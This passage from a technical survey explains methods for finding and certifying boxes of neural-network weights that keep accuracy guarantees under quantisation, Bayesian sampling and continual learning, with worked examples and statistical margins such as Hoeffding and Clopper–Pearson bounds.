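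Star sets are precise but slow to compute. With a movement of 1% in the first fully connected layer of VGG19, verification took an average of two hours per image, whereas IBP would need about four forward passes. A method that searches for a large region has to evaluate its bound many times on many examples, which is impractical at two hours per image.

### Rounding weights to few bits

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Rounding a weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels moves it by at most half the spacing, so the rounded weights lie in a known box. A weight moves by up to 0.2% of its range with 8 bits (256 levels), and by up to 0.024% with 11 bits. The certificate for the first layer of the fully connected digit classifier covers changes of up to 0.03%, so it covers rounding that layer to 11 bits but not to 8 bits, which is common in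 practice.

Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, bound the largest gap, over a finite dataset, between a network and any of its quantised versions up to a given coarseness. They also allow for rounding of the inputs and activations, which a box of weights alone does not cover. One version of their method solves an optimisation problem with products of variables, and a faster one uses IBP. The faster version is fast enough to run during training, which let them train networks to tolerate rounding better. They obtained non-trivial guarantees of accuracy on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects.

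*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) applies the same approach to networks that must also withstand small changes to their inputs, and covers pruning (setting some weights to zero) as well as quantisation. In most conditions tested, its networks had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than networks trained with existing methods.

One can also certify the quantised network directly. A network proved robust in floating-point arithmetic can become vulnerable once it is quantised, so *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapts IBP to the low-bit integer arithmetic that the deployed network uses. The resulting certificate covers one quantised network, while a box certificate covers every rounding of the weights that stays within the box.

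Weng and colleagues used their certified limits to guide their choice of rounded weights. They required each weight to stay within a limit taken from the certified bounds of 100 training images, usually the median. For an eight-layer classifier of house numbers, this raised test accuracy by around 10% over quantisation without the limit. But a median limit exceeds the certified bound for about half of the images, so the rounded network has no certificate for those. For a six-layer network rounded to 6 bits, test accuracy fell gradually as the limit was raised, from 83% at the largest of the 100 bounds to 82.7% at twice that limit and 76.1% at ten times.

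## How certified regions are searched for

The bounds described so far can be used to check a given box, but not to choose which box to check. The search for a good box can use guesswork or approximate optimisation without weakening the guarantee, because a box is certified only if it passes a sound check at the end. A poor search yields a small or unhelpful box, but every network in a certified box still meets the specification. Researchers have tried three search strategies, each of which improves a different quantity.

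| Strategy | What the search improves | Which boxes it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many boxes | the total probability of the networks in the boxes | those in which every network provably meets the requirement |
| Shrinking a wide box | the worst-case loss over the box | the first whose worst-case accuracy passes a chosen level |
| Growing a small box | the size of the box | those whose worst-case score is at most δ |

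### Sampling boxes from a distribution

The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues starts from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights follow a probability distribution. Usually, each weight has its own mean and variance and varies independently of the others. The algorithm draws a network at random from this distribution and puts a box around it, wider for weights with a larger variance. It keeps the box if IBP or LBP proves it safe and discards it otherwise. After thousands of draws, the probabilities of the kept boxes add up to a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the distribution is safe.

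When the weights are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a box is a product over the weights:

P(box) = Πⱼ [Φ((uⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ)]

where lⱼ and uⱼ are the ends of weight j's interval, mⱼ and sⱼ are its mean and standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In the two-weight example, where w₁w₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, suppose both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The safe box from 0.8 to 1.2 then has a probability of 46.6%. A second safe box, with w₁ from 1.2 to 1.4 and w₂ from 0.6 to 1.05, adds 7.8%. At least 54.4% of the networks drawn from this distribution are therefore safe.

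A box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, so in large networks it is tiny unless the intervals are wide. For one box to hold half of the probability in the digit classifier with 478,410 weights, every interval would have to reach about 4.8 standard deviations either side of its mean. If the intervals reached only two standard deviations, the box would have a probability of about 10 to the power −9,675. Wider boxes capture more probability but are more likely to fail the check, so the user has to choose a width that balances the two. Each check is fast. For property 2 of the collision-avoidance network, the 117-second IBP run tried 9,000 boxes, at about 13 milliseconds each.

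Adding the probabilities of overlapping boxes counts the overlap twice. The 2020 algorithm merges such boxes, but the union of two boxes is usually not a box, and the smallest box around both may contain unsafe networks. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses Bonferroni's inequalities instead. The simplest lower bound adds up the boxes' probabilities and subtracts the probability of the overlap of every pair. Each overlap is a box, so the product formula gives its probability. The bound is poor when many boxes overlap heavily. For example, three identical boxes of probability p give a bound of 3p − 3p = 0, although their union has probability p. The bound also requires computing the overlaps of some 40 million pairs for 9,000 boxes.

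The 2023 paper adds an upper bound, using boxes in which every network is unsafe. A network is unsafe if it gives an unacceptable output for at least one input in a given set. A box that fails the safety check may still contain safe networks, either because only some of its networks are unsafe or because the check is too pessimistic. To find a box that is entirely unsafe, the algorithm draws a network, uses a standard attack to look for one bad input, and then propagates that input through the box of weights. If all the possible outputs are unacceptable, every network in the box is unsafe. The probability of safety is then at most one minus the combined probability of the unsafe boxes. In the two-weight example, if both weights lie between 1.3 and 1.6, their product is at least 1.69, so every network in that box is unsafe. The box has a probability of 0.4%, which gives an upper bound of 99.6%.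 Finding more safe and unsafe boxes would narrow the gap between this and the lower bound of 54.4%.

Wicker and colleagues applied both bounds to 40 small Bayesian networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They divided the inputs into 1.8 million regions and reported that the probability of a safe answer was above 98% in about 74% of the regions and below 5% in about 20%, leaving 6% undecided. The computation took 61 hours. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the stated settings, which were five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the sampled weights. An interval of that width holds at most 98.8% of one weight's probability. The networks have more than 1,000 weights, so by the product formula each box could hold at most about four millionths of the total probability, and either the boxes or the calculation must have differed from the description.

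A fixed box size can also be too small or too large for a good starting point. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, enlarge each sampled box in equal steps until the check fails, then keep the last box that passed. In the two-weight example, a box centred at (1, 1) and enlarged in steps of 0.1 passes at half-widths 0.1 and 0.2 but fails at 0.3, because 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, so the method keeps the box of half-width 0.2. A fixed half-width of 0.1 would have captured a quarter of that area, and 0.3 would have captured nothing.

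Their second method also uses the gradient of the safety margin to extend the box in directions that don't reduce the margin. For example, suppose the only requirement is that max(0, w₂ · max(0, w₁)) be at most 1. A symmetric box around (0.5, 0.5) must stop growing when its upper corner reaches (1, 1), but both weights can fall to any value without breaking the requirement. The gradient describes the margin only near the point where it is computed, so the enlarged box can include weights that break the requirement, in which case the check rejects it. On images of digits and everyday objects, Batten and colleagues report bounds up to 40% tighter than those from fixed-size sampling.

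An ordinary network has no distribution over weights to sample from, and the goal is to find a box around its current weights. The box can still be enlarged until the check fails, but there are no probabilities to add up.

### Shrinking a wide box

InterContiNet, the method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, describes each weight's interval by a centre W and a radius ε, and trains the centres and radii in two phases. First, ordinary training moves the centres to suit the new task. Then the centres stay fixed, and the radii start at the largest values that keep the new box inside the previous task's box. Gradient descent reduces the radii from there to lower the worst-case loss, computed with IBP. The first task has no previous box, so the user chooses a starting radius, such as 1 for images of digits.

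To keep the new interval inside the old one, which has centre W* and radius ε*, the method sets

W = W* + tanh(μ) · ε*

ε = s(ν) · min(W* + ε* − W, W − W* + ε*)

The new centre is the old centre plus tanh(μ) times the old radius. Since tanh(μ) is between −1 and 1, the new centre is inside the old interval. The new radius is the distance from the new centre to the nearer end of the old interval, multiplied by s(ν) = 1/(1 + e^−ν), which is between 0 and 1. The new interval therefore fits inside the old one for any real numbers μ and ν. For example, if the old interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4, tanh(μ) = 0.5 puts the new centre at 1.2, which is 0.2 from the upper end. With s(ν) = 0.5, the new radius is 0.1, so the new interval runs from 1.1 to 1.3. The method resets ν to 5 for each task, so the radii begin at 99.3% of the largest value that fits.

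Every interval is symmetric about its centre, so a weight loses room whenever it moves, even before the second phase begins. At a centre of 1.2, the widest interval that fits runs from 1.0 to 1.4, half the width of the old one. A weight that moves close to an end of its interval during the first task can hardly move in later tasks.

The second phase needs a stopping rule because the worst-case loss is lowest when every radius is zero. Training stops when the worst-case accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy. On images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% after the first task, so a fraction of 0.95 gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 90.5%. The method estimates both accuracies from running averages over the last few batches while the radii are changing, so a certificate requires a further calculation over the whole dataset with the final box.

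The paper's stated goal is to find the box with the lowest worst-case loss among those above a minimum size. But the algorithm doesn't enforce a minimum size, and it stops at the first box that passes the accuracy test. It never widens an interval again after the descent has narrowed it too far. The resulting box therefore depends on the starting radius and step size, and may be much smaller than necessary.

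Over many tasks the box can collapse until no weight can move. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* acknowledges this risk and reports that a higher accuracy threshold makes the box shrink faster. Some room remained at the end of its experiments, even after 20 tasks on colour photographs, but the threshold there was 0.05, so the method guaranteed only a twentieth of the accuracy reached on each task. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran InterContiNet for comparison, they found it highly prone to collapse.

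They also criticise its numerical stability. The learning rate for the radii, which sets the length of each step, ranged from 1,000 in one experiment on digits to 10⁻²⁰ in one on photographs. IBP bounds become very loose in larger networks, so the worst-case loss and its slope can be enormous, and only a tiny learning rate keeps the steps from destroying the box. A user who moves to a new architecture therefore has little idea which learning rate to try.

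### Producing boxes with a second network

In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) try to avoid adjusting hundreds of thousands of intervals directly. They train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task has a small box in a low-dimensional embedding space. IBP carries this box through the hypernetwork to give a box of weights, then carries that box through the second network to give the worst-case loss on the task. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and the position of the small box.

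One version ensures that the small boxes of all the tasks overlap. In an embedding space with M dimensions, it gives every interval the radius γ/M, where γ is a constant the user chooses, and the centre (γ/M) · cos(a), where a is trainable. The centre is never further than γ/M from zero, so every interval contains zero and every box contains the origin. The hypernetwork can use a point in the overlap to produce a single set of weights for all the tasks, after which the user no longer needs the hypernetwork.

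Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, which changes the weight boxes of the earlier tasks. HINT discourages this by adding to the loss a penalty on the squared change in the hypernetwork's output at the lowest corner, centre and highest corner of each earlier small box. As with EWC, a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh the penalty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because nothing strictly constrains the updates to the hypernetwork. Krukowski and colleagues say that their guarantee is valid only while the penalty remains effective.

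Even a penalty of zero would not prove that the old box is intact. Suppose the small box has two coordinates, e₁ and e₂, each from −1 to 1, and the hypernetwork first gives a certain weight the value 0 everywhere. After the next task, it gives that weight the value e₁ − e₂. This is still 0 at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the penalty is zero, but at (1, −1) the weight has changed from 0 to 2. The argument that the end points suffice fails because a box with M dimensions has 2ᴹ − 2 other corners.

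HINT was more accurate than InterContiNet in the published comparisons. On ten classes of photographs learned two at a time, HINT reached 90.9% accuracy and InterContiNet 72.6% when the network was told which task each image belonged to. In that setting HINT generates separate weights for each task, so it does not need a common region. With a single set of weights for all tasks, its accuracy on a hundred classes was only about 15%.

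### Growing a box around the current network

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep the current network fixed and look for the largest box T(α) around it, where α again lists the endpoints of all the intervals. They replace the worst average score over the box with its IBP upper bound, written B(α) here, and require B(α) ≤ δ.

To combine the two aims in one formula, they use the Lagrangian

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − B(α))

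The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is a price on breaking the limit. If B(α) exceeds δ by 0.02 and λ is 10, the box loses 0.2 from its size in the formula. A fixed price would have the same weakness as the penalty in EWC, so the method adjusts it as it goes. It looks for the α that maximises L against the λ that minimises it, by repeating two steps:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_d(B(α) − δ))

α ← α + η_p ∇_α(|T(α)| − λB(α))

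where η_d and η_p are step lengths. The first step raises the price while the bound breaks the limit and lowers it when there is slack. The second moves the ends of the intervals in the direction that most increases the size minus the priced score. This is possible because IBP consists of operations with known slopes, so a computer can work out how B(α) changes with each interval end. After every round, the method moves any interval end that has crossed the current weight back to it, so that the box still contains the current network.

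Both updates have the opposite signs in the paper. As written there, they would shrink the box and lower the Lagrange multiplier exactly when the box is unsafe. Those signs would be correct for the negative of the Lagrangian, so this is probably a notation error.

The two-weight example shows how the steps interact when the search covers only squares centred on (1, 1) with half-width a. Size is measured by the logarithm of the area, 2 ln(2a). The output may differ from 1 by at most δ = 0.5, and its largest deviation in the square is B = (1 + a)² − 1. The search starts with a = 0.1, λ = 0, η_p = 0.01 and η_d = 10. The square is safe and λ is zero, so the first round enlarges a to 0.3. The deviation is now 0.69, which exceeds the limit. Over the next three rounds, λ rises to 5.3 and a shrinks to 0.207. After some smaller swings, λ settles at about 3.63 and a at about 0.225, the half-width of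 the largest safe centred square found earlier.

The final Lagrange multiplier measures how quickly the logarithm of the area grows when the limit δ is loosened slightly. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.51 should increase the logarithm by about 0.01 × 3.63, or 0.036, which matches the 3.7% by which the area actually grows.

Three of the first four boxes in this example were unsafe. In a real search the final box can also be unsafe, because each round uses only a random batch of the data (400 images for the digit classifiers). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore compute a separate certificate after the search. They define it as the exact worst average over the box, which is NP-hard to compute in general, but an IBP upper bound on it is enough for a sound guarantee.

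The search finds only a local optimum, because gradient steps stop where no small change to the interval ends helps. A box with very different proportions might be larger. In the two-weight example, infinitely many off-centre boxes share the maximum area of 0.268, and which one the search approaches depends on the starting point. IBP also makes the search stop enlarging the box too early, because it overestimates the score and the search uses that overestimate as the real value.

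### A smooth substitute for accuracy

Gradient steps cannot use accuracy directly. A small change to an interval either leaves the number of correct answers the same or makes it jump, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the interval. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use soft accuracy, which is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the network's scores by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

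For a whole box, the worst-case scores from IBP give the lowest probability of the correct class. In the previous section's worked example, when each weight could move by 0.1, these scores were 0.63 for the correct class and 0.24 for the other, which gives a probability of 0.60. When each weight could move by 0.2, they were 0.32 and 0.80, which gives 0.38. Accuracy computed with IBP drops from 1 to 0 somewhere between these two boxes. Soft accuracy falls gradually, so the search can use it to find which intervals matter most.

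Soft accuracy, the substitute, can be higher or lower than the true accuracy. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on 90 of 100 images and just under 0.5 on the other ten, its soft accuracy is almost 95%. But it may get all ten of those images wrong, which is an error rate of 10%. If it gives the correct class 0.6 on every image, its soft accuracy is only 60%, although it makes no mistakes. The error rate is at most twice the amount by which soft accuracy falls short of 100%, because a wrong answer means that the correct class received at most half of the probability. A soft accuracy of 95% therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10%. For this reason, the search uses soft accuracy only to choose a box, and the final certificate has to use the true specification.

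### Large boxes and useful boxes

The early boxes that worked best for a second task, mentioned in the discussion of size, came from a 1,000-iteration run in which the box was still growing at the end. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the early boxes worked best because the search widens the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the weights that matter for the next task almost frozen.

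Their remedy is to save the box at regular intervals, stop the search before it converges and certify every saved box. For digit images, they ran 200 iterations and saved a box every 20. During later training, the user can choose the saved box nearest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch of new data. Each saved box contains the current network and has its own certificate, so an update that ends inside any one of them is safe. They also suggest, but do not test, preparing boxes that are wide in different directions for different kinds of future task.

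The search also depends on the starting network. After learning two digits, a classifier may very confidently assign every unfamiliar image to one of them, and its weights would then have to move far for it to recognise a third digit. To reduce this problem, the team added a small penalty for confident answers on random noise during the initial training. The penalty changes where the search begins but doesn't affect the proof.

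### Choosing which weights may move

Another way to obtain useful boxes is to decide in advance which weights need room to move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a gentle version, which subtracts a penalty from the size of the box for each important weight in proportion to how far that weight may move. They also describe a strict version, which freezes some weights, and use it in their experiments. They measure importance either with the Fisher information, as EWC does, or with synaptic intelligence, which tracks how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss during training.

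Without data from the next task, the method freezes the weights that matter most for the current task, because changing them is most likely to break the specification. But learning the next task may require changing the same weights. Given a small sample from the next task, which the paper calls a look-ahead buffer, the method can estimate which weights matter for that task and leave them room to change. A hospital might have such a sample if it already plans to add a certain disease to its model.

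The team tested this on two tasks of two handwritten digits each, without indicating at test time which task an image came from. An ordinary search, with no weights frozen in advance, gave a box that allowed an average accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over 15 runs with some of the weights frozen.

| Sample of the next task | Share of weights frozen | Accuracy, Fisher information | Accuracy, synaptic intelligence |
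|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 0.35 ± 0.18 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| yes | 82.5% | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| yes | 90% | 0.38 ± 0.25 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |
| yes | 95% | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.07 ± 0.14 |
| no | 5% | 0.39 ± 0.25 | 0.39 ± 0.24 |
| no | 50% | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.11 |

Freezing 82.5% of the weights raised the average accuracy to 0.73 with the look-ahead sample, while no setting without the sample did better than about 0.39. The two measures of importance gave almost the same results, so knowing something about the next task mattered far more than the choice of measure. The spread between runs is too small to explain the gain from the sample, but a single run can still turn out much worse than the average. The best share to freeze also lies in a narrow range, since accuracy fell below 0.4 at 90%. The team chose 82.5% by comparing results on the second task, and a user with only a small sample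 could do this less reliably.

Freezing weights can help by stopping the search from enlarging the box along weights that the next task will not use. It also removes uncertainty from the IBP calculation, which leaves more of the permitted error for the weights that can move. If the sample of the next task is unrepresentative, the box is less useful, but the guarantee still holds because the certificate depends only on the old task's data.

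When the team fine-tuned classifiers on top of language models, searching with look-ahead samples again did at least as well as the ordinary search. Freezing weights without a look-ahead sample made little difference.

### Computing time

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed several methods on two tasks of handwritten digits, with 50 runs each.

| Method | Total time | Time to compute the region |
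|---|---|---|
| Growing a box | 43.2 s | 12.9 s |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 s | 51.8 s |
| EWC | 15.2 s | – |
| Plain gradient descent | 16.1 s | – |

Growing the box took a quarter of the time that InterContiNet spent shrinking one. The paper that introduced InterContiNet describes shrinking as a small part of training, but in this comparison it took almost three quarters of the total time. These figures depend on the number of passes through the data, and the settings come from the paper that introduced the competing method, so the ratio could differ with other settings.

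The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 27.1 seconds longer than plain gradient descent. Computing the region took 12.9 of those seconds, less than half, although they attribute most of the extra time to it. The rest of the procedure, which includes moving the weights back into the box during training, took the other 14.2 seconds. The method computes the region once for each task, but the time it spends keeping the weights inside grows with the length of the later training.

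## From a finite sample to the true error rate

The bounds on a box apply only to the examples used to compute them. Even if every network in a box gets at most 3% of 10,000 images wrong, the error rate on future images could be higher, because those 10,000 may happen to be easy. The usual solution is to require the worst error rate on the sample to be at most δ − ε, where ε is a margin. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

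### Two margins

Consider a single network first. Let m be its average score on N independent examples, μ its true average and σ² the variance of one score. The variance of m is σ²/N. If m missed μ by at least ε with probability p, this variance would have to be at least pε², so p is at most σ²/(Nε²). This is Chebyshev's inequality. Setting the limit equal to the accepted probability of failure β gives

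ε = σ/√(Nβ)

For an error rate, each score is 0 or 1, so σ is at most ½.

Hoeffding's inequality also uses the fact that the scores lie between fixed limits a and b. For any s > 0, the quantity e^(s(μ−m)) is at least e^(sε) whenever m is too low by ε or more. The probability of this is therefore at most e^(−sε) times the average of e^(s(μ−m)). Because the examples are independent, that average is a product of N factors, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(s²(b−a)²/(8N²)). The choice s = 4Nε/(b−a)² gives the smallest limit, e^(−2Nε²/(b−a)²). Setting this equal to β gives

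ε = (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give both margins. The table shows these margins for an error rate, in percentage points at 95% confidence, next to the margin from an exact binomial calculation.

| Examples | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Exact binomial, if 3% of the sample fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

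With a threshold of 5% and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin allows up to 377 possible errors in the sample. With 200 examples, the margin is larger than the threshold, so even a single network that makes no mistakes cannot pass.

The exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no more errors than were observed. With 200 examples, it can certify a true error rate of at most 5% if no more than four fail. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares such bounds for 200 examples and a true error rate of 10%. The average upper limit was 18.7% for Hoeffding's bound and 14.3% for the exact bound. A third method, which also works for bounded scores other than 0 and 1, gave 15.6%.

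### One bound for infinitely many networks

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state their margins for the score of one updated network. A region contains infinitely many, and some of them may do much better on the sample than on future data. To cover them all, fix the region T and let B(x, y) be the worst score that IBP allows on the example (x, y) for any network in T. Each new example gives a single random number B, within the same limits as the score itself, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. With probability at least 1 − β,

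E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ E[B(x, y)] ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ B(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε for every θ′ in T

The first inequality always holds, because B is at least as high as the score of every network in T on every example. Only the second can fail, and it doesn't involve θ′, so the bound covers the whole region at once with the same margin as for one network. If the IBP bounds allow an error on 350 of 10,000 examples, then with 95% confidence, every network in the box has a true error rate of at most 4.7%.

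The margin is also valid for the exact worst average over the region, even though this is not an average of independent numbers. Some network in T has the highest true error rate or comes arbitrarily close to it. The region and the distribution determine this network independently of the sample, so the margin for a single network applies to it. Its error rate on the sample is at most the worst average over the region, so adding the margin to that average bounds the highest true error rate. *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026) reverses the inequalities in this argument to bound the lowest error that any predictor in a class can achieve. It also requires the class to be fixed independently of the evaluation data.

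The 5% chance of failure applies to the draw of the certifying sample. An unlucky draw may invalidate the guarantee for every later update, but the chance of such a draw is the same for a thousand updates as for one.

### Data that shaped the region

Both arguments fail if the sample was used to choose the region. Suppose that each of 100 rare marks appears in a different 0.1% of images and lights a pixel that is otherwise always dark. A sample of 200 images will miss about 82 of the marks. A search that uses only this sample can widen the box without limit along the weights leading from those 82 pixels, since these weights don't affect any score on the sample. The box may then contain a network that is perfect on the sample but gets up to 8% of future images wrong. A fresh sample of 200 would contain about 16 images with the missed marks and would probably expose the problem.

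*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) gives a simpler counterexample: a function, chosen after seeing the sample, that is zero on every sampled point and takes an adjustable value everywhere else. Its average on the sample is zero for any sample size N, so no margin that shrinks with N can be valid.

Correcting for every box the search could have returned would restore the guarantee, but with simple counting this requires far too many examples. A box for the digit classifier has 956,820 interval ends. If each end is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of about 31 million possible boxes. Covering them all with Hoeffding's inequality would take over 100 billion examples for a margin of one percentage point. Sharper counting might reduce this number, but it is far easier to reserve a sample for the certificate and run the search on the rest of the data.

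The separate sample can still help set the size of the box. Suppose the search has fixed the box's centre and proportions, leaving only its overall scale open. Larger boxes contain smaller ones, so the worst-case score never falls as the scale grows. If an unsafe box passes the test, so do all smaller unsafe boxes. The chance that any unsafe box passes is therefore no higher than the chance that a box that only just breaks the specification passes. A user can therefore run a binary search for the largest passing scale on the certifying sample without increasing the margin.

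### Choosing among saved boxes

Saved boxes with different proportions don't have this nested structure. If ten unsafe boxes each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing each of m boxes at failure probability β/m keeps the chance that any unsafe box passes to at most β. This follows from the union bound, which holds even when the tests share a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learn then Test* that one may then pick any candidate that passed, even by using the same data again.

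Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saved about 10 boxes from their searches for digits and about 100 for photographs. With 10,000 certifying examples, the Hoeffding margin rises from 1.2 percentage points for one box to 1.6 for ten and 1.9 for a hundred. The Chebyshev margin for a hundred boxes is 22.4 points, too large to be useful here.

The correction is needed only if the user wants to discard boxes that fail and keep the others. If all the saved boxes pass at the ordinary margin, any unsafe box among them must have passed its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In an intermediate option, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call fixed sequence testing, the user sets the order of the boxes before seeing the certifying sample, tests each with the ordinary margin and stops at the first failure. A sensible order starts with the boxes that looked safest on the data used for the search.

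These methods assume that the list was complete before certification began. If all the boxes fail, a user may search again with different settings and test the new boxes on the same sample, so the new boxes depend on the old results. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, faced this problem when choosing instructions for a language model that blocks attacks. One of their methods writes new candidates in response to earlier results, but it uses the certifying data only through a restricted procedure. If a bound from the training data agrees well enough with the certifying data, the procedure reveals only that they agree. Otherwise it releases a rounded estimate and uses up part of a limited budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

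### What the published certificates cover

The theory of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calls for an evaluation set held out during training. Their pseudocode, however, uses the same dataset to train the network and then to compute the region, with no other dataset given for the certificate. Their formula for the final certificate is a plain average with no margin, and they report neither a confidence level nor the size of a certifying sample with their results. The published certificates therefore appear to hold only for the examples used. If those examples were also used to compute the region, subtracting a margin is not enough to make the certificates valid for future data.

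The repair would weaken the guarantees for digits by a tolerable amount. A task with two digits has about 2,000 test images, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would be 2.7 points for certifying one box and 3.6 points for certifying ten. The language-model experiments need a different margin because they use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. With 9,000 examples of one class and 1,000 of the other, the Hoeffding margin is 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary accuracy, because the smaller class counts for half of the score.

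*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* acknowledges that InterContiNet's guarantees are computed on the training set and may not account for a shift between training and test data. Even without a shift, the guarantees may not hold on test data, because training fits both the network and its box to the training examples. For example, a network that has memorised its training data makes no errors on that data, whatever its true error rate.

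Zhou and Wang's experiments suggest how often omitting the margin can matter. They studied classifiers that decline to answer when a risk score is too high, and chose the most permissive cut-off whose error rate on 200 examples was at most 5%. Based on 5,000 further examples, the true error rate appeared to exceed 5% in 49% to 73% of trials. A search for a large box similarly pushes the score on its sample towards the allowed limit. But IBP overestimates that score, so a box certified without a margin may well be safe in practice. The size of the overestimate is unknown, and it doesn't replace a statistical guarantee.

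### Recomputing regions from stored examples

In the replay variant of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method, the user keeps some examples from earlier tasks. If the network doesn't reach a target accuracy on a new task, the algorithm draws stored examples, computes a new region around the current weights and continues training there. The new region can extend beyond the old one, so the old certificate no longer covers every network that training may reach.

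The text specifies 200 examples from each earlier task, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 8.7 points. The pseudocode can also be read as drawing 200 in total, which would leave about 50 per task and a margin of 17.3 points if there are four earlier tasks. The algorithm also applies one threshold to the combined data, although the formal problem sets a separate limit for each task. With four equally large tasks, the average error rate can be 5% even if one task has a 20% error rate, provided the other three have no errors.

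Reusing the store adds to the difficulty. In the hardest setting, the algorithm can recompute the region up to seven times per task, or 28 times over the four later tasks. The stored examples shape each region, which influences the weights around which the next one is built, so a later draw from the same store is not independent of the region. Drawing a fresh batch for each region and applying a union bound would solve this, but with 28 regions and 200 fresh examples per task, the margin for a single task would be 12.6 points.

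A larger certifying sample would help more. The largest store in the experiments held 15,000 examples, which is 3,750 per task when divided equally among four earlier tasks. If none of these examples had been used for training or search, they would give a margin of 2.0 points per task for one region.

### Scores without an upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded score, but cross-entropy loss can be arbitrarily large. Chebyshev's inequality allows unbounded scores but needs a known upper bound on the variance. Estimating the variance from the sample and relying on the central limit theorem gives an approximation that can fail badly. Suppose the score is 0 except on one input in 20,000, where it is 100,000. The true average is 5, but a sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such input. Such a sample has an average and estimated variance of zero, so the approximate error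 margin is also zero.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore restrict their strict guarantees to bounded scores and clip the others, replacing φ by max(L, min(φ, U)) for fixed limits L and U. The bound then holds only for the clipped score. With L = 0 and U = 10, the clipped average in the example is 0.0005, although the true average is still 5. Raising U preserves more of the original score, but the Hoeffding margin grows in proportion to U − L. An error rate needs no clipping because it already lies between 0 and 1.

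### Dependent examples and changing distributions

The margins assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution named in the specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this rules out selecting examples by a heuristic, such as keeping only typical ones. Collecting more data also helps less if the examples are correlated. If 10,000 scans come from 200 patients with 50 scans each, and a network gets either all or none of a patient's scans right, the sample is equivalent to only 200 independent examples, and the margin is 8.7 points instead of 1.2.

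Learning a new task doesn't by itself invalidate the guarantee, which concerns only the old task's distribution. But if the old task's inputs change, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner, the certified error rate may no longer hold, even for a network that has not been updated. The error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the change, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A distance of 0.03 can therefore raise a guaranteed 5% to 8%, but users rarely know this distance.

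Zhou and Wang measured the effect of such a change on the exact and betting-based bounds, allowing a 10% chance of failure. In simulations, the error rate exceeded its budget in at most 1% of trials when the calibration and test data came from the same mixture of groups, but in 9% to 30% when the test data came from groups absent from calibration. They found a similar pattern with detectors of AI-generated images, using a 20% error budget. The exact bound never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest image generators, but it always failed when all three were present.

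Certifying each known group separately prevents low error on easy groups from obscuring high error on a hard one. However, each certificate then rests on fewer examples, and none covers groups that nobody has sampled. If data from the changed distribution become available, the user can test the existing box on them without repeating the search. In small environments, Anisimov and colleagues avoid sampling by listing every state where an unsafe action is possible, so their guarantee needs no margin and doesn't depend on how often each state occurs.

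## Keeping updates inside the region

A certificate covers an updated network only if its weights lie in the region. Any ordinary training step can move the weights outside the region, so the user needs a rule that brings them back, which is simple and fast when the region is a box.

### Projection by clipping

Projection replaces the proposed weights θ with the nearest point in the region. The squared distance between two networks is the sum of the squared differences in each weight. A box limits each weight separately, so each difference can be minimised on its own. A weight inside its interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] stays where it is, and a weight outside moves to the nearer end:

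Π(θ)ᵢ = min(uᵢ, max(lᵢ, θᵢ))

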